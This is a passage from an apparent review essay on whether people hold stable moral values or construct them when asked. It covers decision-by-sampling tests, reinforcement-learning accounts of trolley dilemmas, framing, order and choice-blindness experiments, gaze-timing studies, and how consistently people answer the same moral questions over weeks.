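If recent experience sets the comparison sample, experimenters should be able to change what people prefer by showing them different amounts first. Several early studies seemed to confirm this. In one, *How Incidental Values From the Environment*, Ungemach et al. showed people one of two sets of prices before they chose between gambles. But the two sets differed both in range and in how the gambles' prizes ranked among the prices, so either difference could have caused the result, as Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin point out in *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*. Other studies gave different groups different test questions, or relied on statistical models whose estimates later proved unreliable. Stewart's own research group withdrew one of its conclusions because of unreliable estimates.

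Forsgren and colleagues designed a cleaner test and published their predictions in advance. Participants first made 60 choices, which involved mostly small sums for some and mostly large sums for others. Everyone then made the same six choices between a safer option and a riskier one with a higher reward, such as a 77% chance of $3.20 against a 60% chance of $4.00. The theory predicts that people who have just seen small sums will find the higher reward more impressive and take more risks. Among the 728 people in the analysis, the small-sum group chose the riskier option 45% of the time and the large-sum group 44%. The data favoured no effect over an effect by about 12 to 1.

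The description of the options also made a large difference in the experiment. Half the participants read that the options were gambles, and half read that they were paid jobs on the website where they had signed up. For the jobs, the percentage was the chance that the client would approve the work. Among people with little experience of the site, around 60% of choices were risky when the options were jobs and under 30% when they were gambles. The difference was much smaller among experienced users.

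Forsgren and colleagues conclude that the theory is false for this kind of choice, provided that independent laboratories can replicate the result. They also describe a version that could survive, in which people sample only from long-term memory and the setting determines which memories come up. Values would then be steadier, because a lifetime of memories changes slowly. A Nottingham thesis, *Decision by sampling and rank order effects in value judgement*, found that the theory also predicted behaviour rather poorly when people had experienced many more values than they could hold in mind at once, as anyone who follows the news normally has.

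All of these tests used money or similar rewards, so they don't overturn the findings on death tolls. But they weaken the case that a few numbers seen in the last ten minutes generally change what people value.

### Habit and planning on a footbridge

The second theory is about the two systems that Liu and colleagues describe, which Kool et al. (2018) call model-free and model-based. The model-free system gradually builds up an action's value from experience, and the model-based system plans from knowledge of how the world works.

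Suppose the egg shopper has bought the same free-range brand for years and then reads that its hens live in cages. If she values the purchase by planning, its value drops at once, because she no longer expects it to help any hens. Its model-free value stays high, because it comes from years of satisfying purchases and reading one news story doesn't change it, so she may still reach for the same carton automatically.

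Cushman (2013) proposed that this division explains moral conflicts that psychologists had usually described as emotion versus reason. The standard example is the footbridge case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Many people think pushing him would be wrong, even though four fewer people would die.

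The model-free system would arrive at that verdict through the history of the act. As a child, a person pushes someone and gets a scolding. A common learning rule moves the stored value part of the way towards each new result:

new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

If, for illustration, a scolding counts as −10 and the learning rate α is 0.2, the value of pushing goes from 0 to −2 after the first scolding, to −3.6 after the second and to about −4.9 after the third. On the bridge, the system retrieves −4.9 for pushing and 0 for standing still, without taking the five people on the track into account.

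The model-based system multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose each death counts as −1, and the push has a 90% chance of stopping the trolley but leaves all six people dead if it fails. Pushing is then worth (0.9 × −1) + (0.1 × −6) = −1.5 and doing nothing is worth −5, so this system favours the push.

Researchers often model the combined result as a weighted average. If both systems have equal weight, pushing scores −3.2 and standing still scores −2.5, so the person refuses to push. If the model-based system has 70% of the weight, pushing scores about −2.5 and standing still scores −3.5, so she pushes. The systems are less likely to conflict if she can instead save the five by switching the trolley onto a track with one person on it, because few people have been punished for throwing switches.

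Liu and colleagues cite research on what shifts this balance, including evidence that larger rewards increase model-based control and that people treat complicated planning as something to avoid. A person might therefore plan more carefully when the stakes are high and fall back on habit when the consequences are hard to work out. Moral decisions often have both high stakes and complicated consequences, so it is hard to predict whether a person will plan or rely on habit.

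Some models add a third, Pavlovian system, which reacts automatically to good or bad prospects and can cut planning short at an unpleasant one. On the bridge, someone might imagine the man falling and stop before considering the five people who would survive. She would then refuse to push him because her planning had stopped early, an explanation that doesn't require a stored value for pushing.

In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, Ayars (2016) raises three objections to Cushman's account. First, people learn to avoid many actions that they don't consider wrong, such as touching a stove after being burned by one, so moral judgment must involve more than bad past experience with an action. Second, there is little evidence for one of the account's main predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different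 moral judgments when everything else is equal. Third, people judge deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm, and the account can explain this only with assumptions that lack support.

The second objection matters most for the argument about stated values, because Liu and colleagues have to extend findings about reward learning to moral judgment. Cushman (2015) gives them some support, concluding in a later review that people make decisions about each other using mechanisms remarkably similar to those they use for themselves. But Cushman also treats it as unexplained why people feel that morality places an absolute limit on what they may do. A large enough benefit would outweigh a value of −4.9, so that value is not an absolute limit.

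### Lasting beliefs applied differently

In *Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Bartels, Bauman and colleagues (2015) use "moral flexibility" to mean that people are strongly motivated to act on their moral beliefs, but that context influences which beliefs they apply. Their opening example is a doctor whose terminally ill patient is in unrelenting pain and asks for drugs to end his life. She believes that doctors must not kill, but also that she would make the same request in his place. A small change in the circumstances could lead her to agree or refuse without changing either belief.

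Context can also affect what a single belief requires. A parent who believes in doing no harm will usually be gentle, but may decide that a child needs "tough love" now to do well later. Bartels and colleagues argue that such inconsistency may mean only that researchers' model of the decision leaves something out, so researchers should not automatically treat it as bias, error, hypocrisy or weakness.

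In a study by Ritov and Baron, some participants said that causing the extinction of a fish species was unacceptable however great the benefits. Participants then read about a dam that, if opened, would save 20 species upstream and kill two downstream. Those who had called causing an extinction unacceptable were less likely than others to open the dam, and more likely to refuse even if opening it would kill only one species. Software that recorded "preventing extinctions" as their highest value would have advised them to open it. Their answers to the first question were probably sincere, but that question was about causing extinctions, and a rule against causing them is different from a goal of having as few as possible.

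Bartels and colleagues also review evidence that moral beliefs feel more like facts than like tastes. Participants in a study by Goodwin and Darley thought that when two people disagree about a moral statement, one of them must be mistaken, much as they did for factual statements. Other studies found that rulings by respected authorities such as the US Supreme Court do little to change people's moral attitudes. This resistance is evidence that moral attitudes are at least partly stable. The feeling that moral beliefs are objective is weaker evidence, because people can be confident in preferences they have only just constructed, as they were in the experiments on unpleasant noises.

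Moral flexibility can explain too much as a theory. It can attribute the doctor's refusal to a context that brought out her belief about killing, or her agreement to one that brought out her sympathy for the patient. To test the idea, researchers need to predict which belief or feeling a given context will bring out. Bartels and colleagues acknowledge that no comprehensive model of moral judgment yet does this, although research has identified parts of one.

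### What has to be there before the question

Decision by sampling comes closest to the strong constructive view, on which nothing in the mind bears on the answer before someone asks. Olivola's web page *Decision by Sampling (DbS)* describes preferences as emerging "spontaneously" from the events people observe and the way they compare them. But a person has to remember those events, and ranking them doesn't determine which end of the ranking is good. She can learn that 40 is large by comparing it with a handful of smaller numbers, but she must already care about people's lives to conclude that a policy saving 40 of them is good. She also has to decide how much lives count against money, which the theory doesn't specify. It doesn't specify how people combine values either, so Forsgren and colleagues had to check that their predictions held whether people added, averaged or multiplied the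 values of a prize and its probability. Under the theory, 40 lives have no fixed value. That is a bold claim about quantities, but it is compatible with the moderate view, on which people build specific preferences from values they already hold.

The learning theory fits the strong view even less well. The model-free system saves a value after each experience and retrieves it when needed. The model-based system does construct its verdict, but from beliefs about the world and values the person already attaches to outcomes. The theory of moral flexibility also assumes lasting beliefs. All three theories therefore support the moderate view, and the evidence Liu and colleagues draw on doesn't show that people have no moral values until asked to state them.

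It may still support their doubts that people can report those values accurately. In the footbridge example, both systems kept the same stored values, and the verdict reversed because the weight moved from 50% to 70%. As with choices and prices for gambles, a defender of stored values would need an independent reason to call one system's answer the person's true preference. Cushman's account explains why the person is torn and is consistent with the person having two lasting answers and no settled way to combine them.

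She may also be unable to report one of the two. A person can describe the outcomes she wants, but she may not discover how strongly she objects to pushing someone until she imagines doing it. If so, a question about how much she values saving lives would miss part of what determines her judgment. It is uncertain how large that part is, because the theory is about choosing between actions and does not clearly predict what happens when people describe their values in general terms.

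## Experiments in which wording, order, options and timing change moral answers

If people form moral judgments when they are asked a question, asking it differently should change some of those judgments. Psychologists have varied the wording of moral dilemmas, the order in which people read them, the options offered and when people have to answer. They have also secretly altered people's written answers and asked them to explain the altered versions.

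The view that people have stored values requires these effects to be small compared with the differences between people. The moderate constructive view predicts large effects on questions people have never settled and small effects on questions they have.

### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% favoured the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group favoured the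 first programme.

Fixed attitudes to lives could produce both answers. People become less sensitive to each extra life as the numbers rise, which makes the gamble attractive when they count deaths and the certain option attractive when they count lives saved. The wording may change only whether people count up from everyone dying or down from everyone living.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants that described the same moral options in positive or negative terms. They measured the effect of wording as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average answers to the two wordings divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. When separate groups read the two wordings, the average d was 0.50. If half the readers of one wording approved of an action, an effect of that size would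 mean that about 70% of the readers of the other wording approved.

That average is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find something. McDonald and colleagues plotted the size of each effect against its precision. Without publication bias, the small, imprecise studies should have scattered evenly around the average, but few of them showed weak effects. Many results were also at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. To correct for this, they added 93 hypothetical results to make the plot symmetrical. The average effect fell to 0.22 standard deviations, which in the same example would take approval from 50% to nearly 60%. This correction is rough, since small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons, and McDonald and colleagues put the true effect somewhere between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation.

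Most of the evidence also comes from a single puzzle. Of the 243 effects sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from versions that changed the numbers or replaced the disease with another catastrophe. These two sets had average effects of 0.54 and 0.53. The average for everything except the original problem was 0.46, so the 36 effects from unrelated scenarios were probably smaller. The puzzle requires people to gamble with lives, which few of them have had to think about.

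Some critics object that the two wordings don't give people the same information. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, so even someone with stable values could answer the two versions differently. McDonald and colleagues reply that this objection has to be argued case by case, and that framing effects still show judgments to be unreliable wherever the wordings are equivalent.

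Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, pooled 46 samples with 9,672 participants and found that people gave somewhat more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas in a foreign language than in their native one. The effect was 0.23 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d. It was larger, at 0.32, in "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push the man off the footbridge. Zhu and colleagues found no reliable effect for impersonal dilemmas overall or for judgments of everyday moral situations.

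### How many people give a different answer

In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2016) estimates how often framing changes an individual judgment. One of her examples is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron about a man called Nick, who lies about a defect in the car he is selling. Of the people who read about Nick lying to a stranger first, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton subtracts one figure from the other and concludes that there is a 22% chance that order determined a given person's judgment.

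She did the same for a range of studies of wording and order. Where researchers had detected an effect, she estimated that on average about 80% of judgments would have stayed the same. She considers that reliable enough for people to trust such judgments, at least provisionally.

McDonald and colleagues object that a difference between groups does not give the chance that a randomly chosen person's judgment depends on the frame. In the car example, subtracting one group's percentage from the other's gives only the net change. Suppose that 34 people in 100 would condemn the lie to the friend more strongly only in the first order, while 12 would do so only in the second. The group figures would still be 88% and 66%, but 46 people would have changed their answers. The experiment therefore implies that between 22% and 46% of participants would have answered differently in the other order, and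 that at most 78% would have answered the same. But Demaree-Cotton's average is pessimistic in another respect, because it leaves out every question on which researchers looked for an effect and found none.

Demaree-Cotton also notes that if framing determines a fifth of judgments, everyone might be vulnerable on a fifth of occasions, or a fifth of people might be vulnerable all the time. In the second case, most people could state their moral preferences without much trouble. She could not tell which was true from the data she had, but she suspects that some people are more susceptible to some kinds of framing and that nobody is immune to all of them.

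Researchers can learn more by showing both versions to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four kinds of moral framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. People sometimes answer an identical question differently the second time, so researchers using this design need to compare the number who switch between frames with the number who would have switched anyway.

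Counting switched answers also misses changes in how strongly people hold a view. *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that even if people mostly keep the same intuitions under different frames, the frames may affect how strong those intuitions are, and that this alone is a problem for moral philosophy. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to record how much a person cares about something. A respondent might say in both versions of a question that lying is wrong, but rate it 6 in one and 9 in the other. Software that weighs honesty against kindness might then give her different advice depending on which rating it used.

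Answers could change in these ways even if the underlying beliefs were stable. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog points out that someone can have several stable intuitions that can't all be true. For example, suppose one drunk driver gets home safely and another kills a pedestrian. A person may firmly believe that the second driver deserves more blame, that the two drivers behaved equally badly, and that luck shouldn't affect how much blame anyone deserves. Her answer about the drivers could depend on which of these beliefs the question brings to mind. This explanation is close to the theory of moral flexibility, and it gives defenders of stored values a good reply to the framing experiments. But it also makes those stored values less useful, because a list of them would include the contradictions.

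### Philosophers and the order of cases

The most consistent order effects come from trolley problems. Demaree-Cotton reports an experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello in which people judged whether it was acceptable to switch the trolley onto the track with one person. When they read that case first, 94% found it acceptable, compared with 78% when they had just read the footbridge case. Verdicts on the footbridge case hardly changed, with 46% finding it acceptable to push the man in one order and 48% in the other.

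The order of the cases may affect people's answers because they want to be consistent. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death notices that throwing the switch also kills one person to save five, and becomes less comfortable with it. Someone who judges the switch first apparently feels less pressure to approve of the push. If this is right, people in these experiments are reasoning, but their conclusions depend on which case they judge first.

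Moral philosophers ought to be the hardest people to influence in this way. They know the cases, have often published on them, and train students to notice irrelevant differences. But when Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested philosophers in 2012 on trolley problems and several other kinds of case, order affected their judgments about as much as it affected everyone else's. One pair of cases compared taking a life vest from a person in danger with failing to offer one. Demaree-Cotton lists how far order changed the share of people who judged the two equally good or bad:

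| Group | Taking the vest first | Withholding the vest first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 44% | 33% | 11 points |
| Academics in other fields | 42% | 23% | 19 points |
| Philosophers | 38% | 25% | 13 points |
| Ethicists with a doctorate | 38% | 17% | 21 points |

The follow-up study *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether philosophers would do better when encouraged to reflect. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They rated two trolley-type cases, shown in random order, on a scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. They then chose between programmes in two scenarios modelled on the disease problem, one about lives saved and one about deaths. Half first read instructions to reflect, consider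 arguments on both sides, and think about how they might respond to different versions or descriptions of each case. This group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and had no time limit.

Both wording and order substantially affected philosophers' answers, no less than they affected those of the other academics. The instructions and the delay did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among participants who said they knew the trolley problem or the research on framing, claimed expertise on these issues, or reported having had a stable opinion before the study.

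That last result is a problem for the stored-value view, because a person who simply retrieves a verdict she has already reached on the trolley problem shouldn't be affected by the preceding case. Perhaps some of these philosophers had a stable opinion about which theory is correct but had never decided how bad the act was on a seven-point scale. Fifteen seconds is also a short time to reflect, although a philosopher who has taught the problem for twenty years has presumably done most of her reflecting already.

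After judging the cases, participants in the 2012 study said whether they accepted certain general principles, which is even closer to stating their values. One was the doctrine of double effect, which, in the version they read, holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one person as a side effect of saving them. Among philosophers, 62% endorsed it when the side-effect cases had come first, compared with 46% when the cases of killing as a means had come first. Everyone had read the same cases by then, so a difference in information can't explain the gap. Some philosophers seem to have chosen the principle that best fitted the verdicts they had just given.

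Schwitzgebel and Cushman call this evidence tentative, and it is mixed. For philosophers, order also affected a principle about moral luck, but not one about the difference between acts and omissions. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern. Still, the evidence suggests that moving from concrete cases to general principles doesn't remove the influence of context. It also complicates Giubilini and Savulescu's hope that their advisor will move users towards reflective equilibrium, because people who meet the same cases in a different order could reach different equilibria.

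### One option or two

An option can look acceptable on its own and bad beside an alternative. Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, studied how this affects protected values. Psychologists use that term for rules like the one some of Ritov and Baron's participants had against causing extinctions. Bartels counted students as having a protected value for something if they called harming it "not acceptable no matter how great the benefits".

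The 48 students then rated decisions by government officials on seven subjects. In one problem, an epidemic will kill 600 children unless an official approves a vaccine that kills some of the children who receive it. Julie doesn't want to kill any children, so she withholds the vaccine and all 600 die. Rich works out that the vaccine will kill 480 and approves it. When students rated one decision at a time on a scale from 1 to 8, they rated officials like Rich lower on subjects where they had a protected value (an average of 4.30) than on subjects where they had none (5.39). Officials like Julie got about the same rating either way (4.07 with a protected value and 4.17 without).

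About two months later, 32 of the same students rated the decisions again, this time seeing both officials together. They strongly preferred the official who acted, on all seven topics and regardless of their protected values. The effect was large, with the choice between acting and not acting accounting for 63% of the variation not explained by other factors (partial eta squared = 0.63). Bartels thinks the comparison drew attention to the number of deaths, which outweighed the rule against doing harm.

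Every student rated the decisions singly first and side by side second, so the passage of time or practice may have contributed to the change in their ratings. The comparison also gave them new information, since the story about Julie doesn't include the number of children the vaccine would kill. But that can't explain why they rated Julie's decision badly, because learning that the vaccine would have killed 480 children should, if anything, make her refusal easier to defend.

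The first half of the experiment partly supports the stored-value view. The students stated their rules in the abstract, and after an unrelated questionnaire those rules still predicted how they would judge particular officials. People who say that some harm is never acceptable are therefore reporting something real about themselves. But they overstate its scope, since "no matter how great the benefits" did not describe how they judged when the benefits were plain to see. Bartels argues that people with protected values also care more than most about what happens to what they want to protect. A rule and a concern for consequences can both be lasting, and the layout of the page can affect which one prevails.

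Adding an option can have a similar effect, even if nobody should want to choose it. Alex Wiegmann and Karina Meyer reported in 2015 that people became more willing to approve of killing the heavy man in a trolley dilemma when the dilemma included other ways to intervene. With Joachim Horvath, they found in *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* (2020) that expert philosophers were susceptible too. A stored ranking of two actions should not depend on whether a third is available, but seeing several options may encourage people to compare numbers of deaths, as in Bartels's experiment.

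### Defending an answer one never gave

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a conjuring trick to reverse the moral opinions people had recorded in a survey. They asked 160 volunteers to rate how much they agreed with 12 statements, which were either general moral principles or claims about current controversies. When a volunteer turned the page, a glued patch on the clipboard lifted off some of the statements and exposed others underneath, two of which meant the opposite of the originals. A person who had agreed that governments should not be allowed to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should be allowed to.

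The researchers then asked the volunteers to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. Volunteers missed about half of the reversals, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. Just over half argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original rating on at least one statement.

In *Observing and influencing preferences in real time*, Pärnamets (2015) looked for physical signs that people notice a swapped answer but are too polite to mention it, although he used faces instead of moral statements. His 76 participants chose the face they preferred from each of 36 pairs, and on eight occasions the computer then showed them the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They detected 59% of these swaps. When they did, their pupils widened more and they responded faster than when they accepted the swap, which suggests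 that they hadn't noticed the swaps they accepted.

The volunteers in the moral survey may have forgotten what they wrote. This is a more modest explanation than saying they had no opinions to begin with. People don't usually memorize the numbers they circle on a questionnaire, and someone can forget an answer and still hold the view behind it.

But poor memory for answers can't be the whole explanation. A volunteer who firmly opposes government surveillance should object when she reads a statement supporting it in her own handwritten survey, even if she has forgotten her rating. If she argues for surveillance, either she didn't have a firm view or she gave more weight to the apparent record of her opinion. People usually have good reason to trust such records, since experimenters seldom tamper with them.

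Someone who argues for surveillance after having rejected it may care about both privacy and catching terrorists, and may have known the arguments for each side for years. If so, the trick changes which side she takes without giving her any new values. This fits the moderate view, that people store their values but not the balance between them. The strong view, that people have no moral preferences before they are asked, does not easily explain why they noticed the other half of the reversals.

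False feedback can also influence what people choose next. In a second study in his thesis, Pärnamets had pairs of people decide together which of two strangers, shown in photographs, would make the better flatmate, and secretly swapped some of their choices. The pairs detected 35% of the swaps, compared with 20% for individuals. When pairs saw the same photographs again, the false feedback had changed their preferences. If this also happens with moral questions, an answer that people gave, or only think they gave, could influence their later answers. A person who reviews the settings in her moral advisor and finds them reasonable has not necessarily confirmed that they were right.

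### Interrupting people at the right moment

Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, claim that an experimenter can influence a moral answer just by choosing when to ask for it. They played recorded statements such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" to participants in London. Two answers then appeared on a screen, in this case "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable", while a camera tracked the participant's eyes. The computer had picked one answer at random as the target. Once the participant had looked at the target for at least three-quarters of a second and at the other for at least a quarter of a second, both answers disappeared and the participant had to choose.

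In the first experiment with random targets, 20 people chose the target 58.2% of the time. In a repeat, 21 people who could also answer early if they had already decided chose it 55.4% of the time. Nobody reported noticing that the timing was connected to their eye movements, and on average they rated the questions as fairly important (4.91 out of 7). Their answers depended more on where they were looking when they were interrupted than on how long they had looked at each option in total.

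The explanation relies on evidence accumulation, a standard account of decision making in which a person keeps a running tally of how far the considerations favour one option over the other. The tally drifts towards the better option, with a lot of random variation, and she decides when it has moved far enough. Looking at an option makes her think about it, which pushes the tally in its favour. If something interrupts her before she decides, she chooses whichever option is ahead at the time, although it might have fallen behind a second later.

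Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley repeated the study and published a critical paper in 2018. They could bias some perceptual judgments with this method, but not moral ones, and they thought the original analysis was flawed. If a participant hadn't looked at the target for long enough after three seconds, the computer asked for an answer anyway, and Pärnamets and colleagues left these trials out of their main results. Someone who firmly believes that murder is never justifiable may glance at "sometimes justifiable" and look away. If that was the target, the trial times out and is excluded, whereas a trial with her own answer as the target is more likely to count. Excluding time-outs therefore makes people appear to follow the target even if the timing doesn't influence them.

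Counting every trial solves the problem, because the computer picked its targets at random. Pärnamets and colleagues also reported results for all trials. People chose the target 53.8% of the time in the first experiment with random targets and 53.3% in the repeat, both significantly above chance but much closer to it. In Newell and Le Pelley's data, the effect on moral judgments disappeared when every trial was counted.

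Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, tried to reconcile the results. Spivey had worked on the original study. They suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants came from a different culture and had firmer opinions on some of the questions, so they selected 36 moral questions on which students at their own university were almost evenly split. They tested 56 students on these and on 36 filler questions, such as whether bacteria can live in boiling water. They did not check whether opinion on the filler questions was divided.

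| Questions | Target chosen, time-outs left out | Target chosen, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 62.7% | 52.3% |
| Filler | 65.7% | 49.0% |

The filler questions confirm the criticism. Leaving out the time-outs produced an apparent effect of more than 15 points, but the effect disappears when every trial is counted. For the moral questions, 52.3% was significantly above chance in the simple test that the earlier researchers had used, but not in a more careful analysis that allowed for differences between participants and between questions (p = 0.087). If the effect is real, it amounts to less than one extra answer for the target in 36 questions.

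Falandays and Spivey also simulated the experiment with a drift-diffusion model, the usual mathematical form of evidence accumulation. In every simulated millisecond, the tally in favour of the option that the person is looking at changes by

d(A − θB) + W

where A is the value of that option, B is the value of the other one, θ is a discount on whatever is out of view, d sets the speed and W is random noise. They set θ to 0.5 and d to 0.001, and gave both options a value of 0.5 to represent an evenly balanced moral question. Each millisecond of looking at an option then adds 0.001 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.00025 to its side. A person who looks at the target for 750 milliseconds and at the alternative for 250 ends up with a push of 500 × 0.00025 = 0.125 towards the target. Over the same second, the noise has a typical size of about 0.32 (0.01 per millisecond, times the square root of 1,000). The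 push is therefore fairly weak, and on its own it would put the target ahead about 65% of the time.

For a lopsided question, they set the values to 0.8 and 0.2. Looking at the better option moves the tally towards it by 0.0007 per millisecond. Looking at the worse one still moves the tally towards the better option, by 0.0002 per millisecond, because the better option is worth more even at the half weight given to whichever option she isn't looking at. When a person has a clear preference, her tally therefore moves towards it on average wherever she looks, so an interruption is less likely to come while the tally favours the worse option.

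Falandays and Spivey say that the simulation approximates their data remarkably well, but its fit is uneven. Across all trials, the simulated participants chose the target 58% of the time on balanced questions and 55% on lopsided ones, compared with 52% and 49% for the students. The model therefore predicts an effect on lopsided questions that the students didn't show on the filler questions. However, Falandays and Spivey had not adjusted the model's settings to fit the data, and the filler questions also differed in that their answers were always "yes" and "no" and nobody had to read both.

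This explanation of the gaze experiments starts with stored values, even though the experiments seem to favour the constructive view. The two values, 0.8 and 0.2, are set before the simulated person looks at anything. The model constructs an answer from them, and the timing matters most when they are nearly equal.

### Large effects and resistant questions

The effects are hard to rank on a single scale, because researchers measured them in different ways. This table starts with those that have the most evidence behind them:

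| Change | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative wording | 0.22 to 0.50 standard deviations | 146 experiments, mostly on versions of one problem |
| Order of cases | Usually 10 to 30 percentage points on the questions it affects | Several research groups, including tests of experts |
| Foreign language | 0.23 standard deviations | 46 samples, with a reliable overall effect only in personal dilemmas |
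| Secretly reversed answers | 69% of people missed at least one of two | One moral survey, supported by studies with faces |
| Judging decisions side by side | Large | 32 students, all tested in the same sequence |
| Timing by gaze | 2 to 4 percentage points above chance, or nothing | Disputed |

Smells and cleanliness are probably among the weaker influences on moral answers. According to McDonald and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin found that such surroundings affect moral judgment less than many psychologists had claimed.

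Demaree-Cotton expects most moral opinions to be more stable than the ones in these experiments. Research on framing outside morality suggests that the effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes, as many do about abortion, or when the matter concerns them personally. Experimenters tend to use strange dilemmas in which it is hard to tell what is right. She cites the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, who insists that no change of wording or context would alter his belief that it is wrong to torture a child. Hardly anyone has tested such beliefs, presumably because the result seems obvious, so published studies probably exaggerate how easily moral judgments change in general.

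People who think their opinion is settled may still be easy to influence, as the philosophers found. How easily an answer changes also depends on the kind of influence. The order of the cases barely changes verdicts on pushing the man off the footbridge, but people are more willing to approve of personal harms like this one when they read about them in a foreign language. The gaze experiments suggest that answers are easier to influence when the options are evenly balanced, and Falandays and Spivey deliberately chose questions of that kind. If so, it should be easier to influence how much weight people give to honesty against kindness than whether they think honesty matters at all.

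## How stable moral answers are over days and years

People also change their moral answers when the question stays the same. Suppose the egg shopper says in a survey on Monday that honesty matters more than kindness, and says the opposite in the same survey on Friday. On the stored-value view, she has one ranking and misread it on one of the two days. On the constructive view, she may have worked out a new ranking each time. Psychologists can measure her response stability, how often she gives the same answer to the same question on different occasions. But either view can explain a low figure, and finding a result that only one of them can explain takes some work.

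### The same dilemmas a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave people six dilemmas in which someone can save five lives by causing one death. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later, they answered the same dilemmas again, with only the characters' names changed. Of the 461 people recruited, 288 came back and passed the attention checks. Each person read the dilemmas in the same order both times, so order effects can't explain any changes in their answers.

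On average, 49% of people rated a dilemma differently the second time, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. The share who crossed ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Those who crossed moved about three and a half points on average, so most of them made more than a small shift around the midpoint. The correlation between the two weeks' ratings averaged 0.66, where 1 would mean the first week's ratings perfectly predicted the second's.

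A reversal rate of 14% could come from very different populations. Everyone might have a usual verdict on each dilemma and occasionally give the opposite one. If e is the chance of giving the opposite verdict, two answers differ when exactly one of them is unusual, which has probability 2e(1 − e). This equals 0.14 when e is about 0.076, or roughly one answer in 13. The rate would also be 14% if 28% of people answered every dilemma at random and everyone else never changed their answers.

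If everyone were equally likely to reverse an answer, about 40% of people would reverse none of their answers to the six dilemmas (0.86 to the sixth power). If the reversals came only from a minority who answered at random, about 72% would reverse none. The actual figure was 46%, much closer to the first estimate. Most people seem to waver occasionally, which is also how Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong interpret their data.

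They also tested whether people had changed their minds because they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them. A considered change of mind should last, so they asked everyone to return for a third week and analysed the answers of 241 people. Those who had reversed a judgment between the first two weeks had about five times the odds of reversing it again. Random error would produce this pattern, because a single odd answer in the second week creates two changes, one away from the person's usual verdict and one back to it. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma through thought or discussion, but they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking hardly predicted who would change.

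People also didn't seem to be growing more confident. Growing confidence should have moved their second ratings towards the ends of the scale, but only 45% of the changes that stayed on one side of the midpoint went in that direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong didn't test whether tiredness, mood or surroundings had affected the answers, so they couldn't rule out such influences.

### Who should get the kidney

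In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, a kind of decision hospitals have to make. There were ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 choices. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize.

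In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their number of elderly dependents, their time spent waiting, the hours a week they would be able to work, and their weight. The researchers meant three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to divide opinion. In one contested pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Participants chose A 53% of the time.

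Boerstler and colleagues defined a person's stability on a pair as the share of her answers that matched her more frequent choice. Average stability was at least 99% on the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on the contested pairs.

That range makes the choices look more stable than they were. Nobody can score below 50%, because everyone must choose one of the two patients at least half the time, and someone who tossed a coin for each of 20 answers would average about 59%. The study's reported averages and spreads imply that two answers picked at random from the same person on the same contested pair would differ about a fifth of the time. By that measure, these choices were slightly less stable than the verdicts on the dilemmas, though the dilemmas also offered a neutral answer.

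Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. That is a strict standard, because each pair appeared twice a session and each person gave 120 answers in total. Someone who gave her usual answer 99% of the time would still have about a 70% chance of departing from it at least once.

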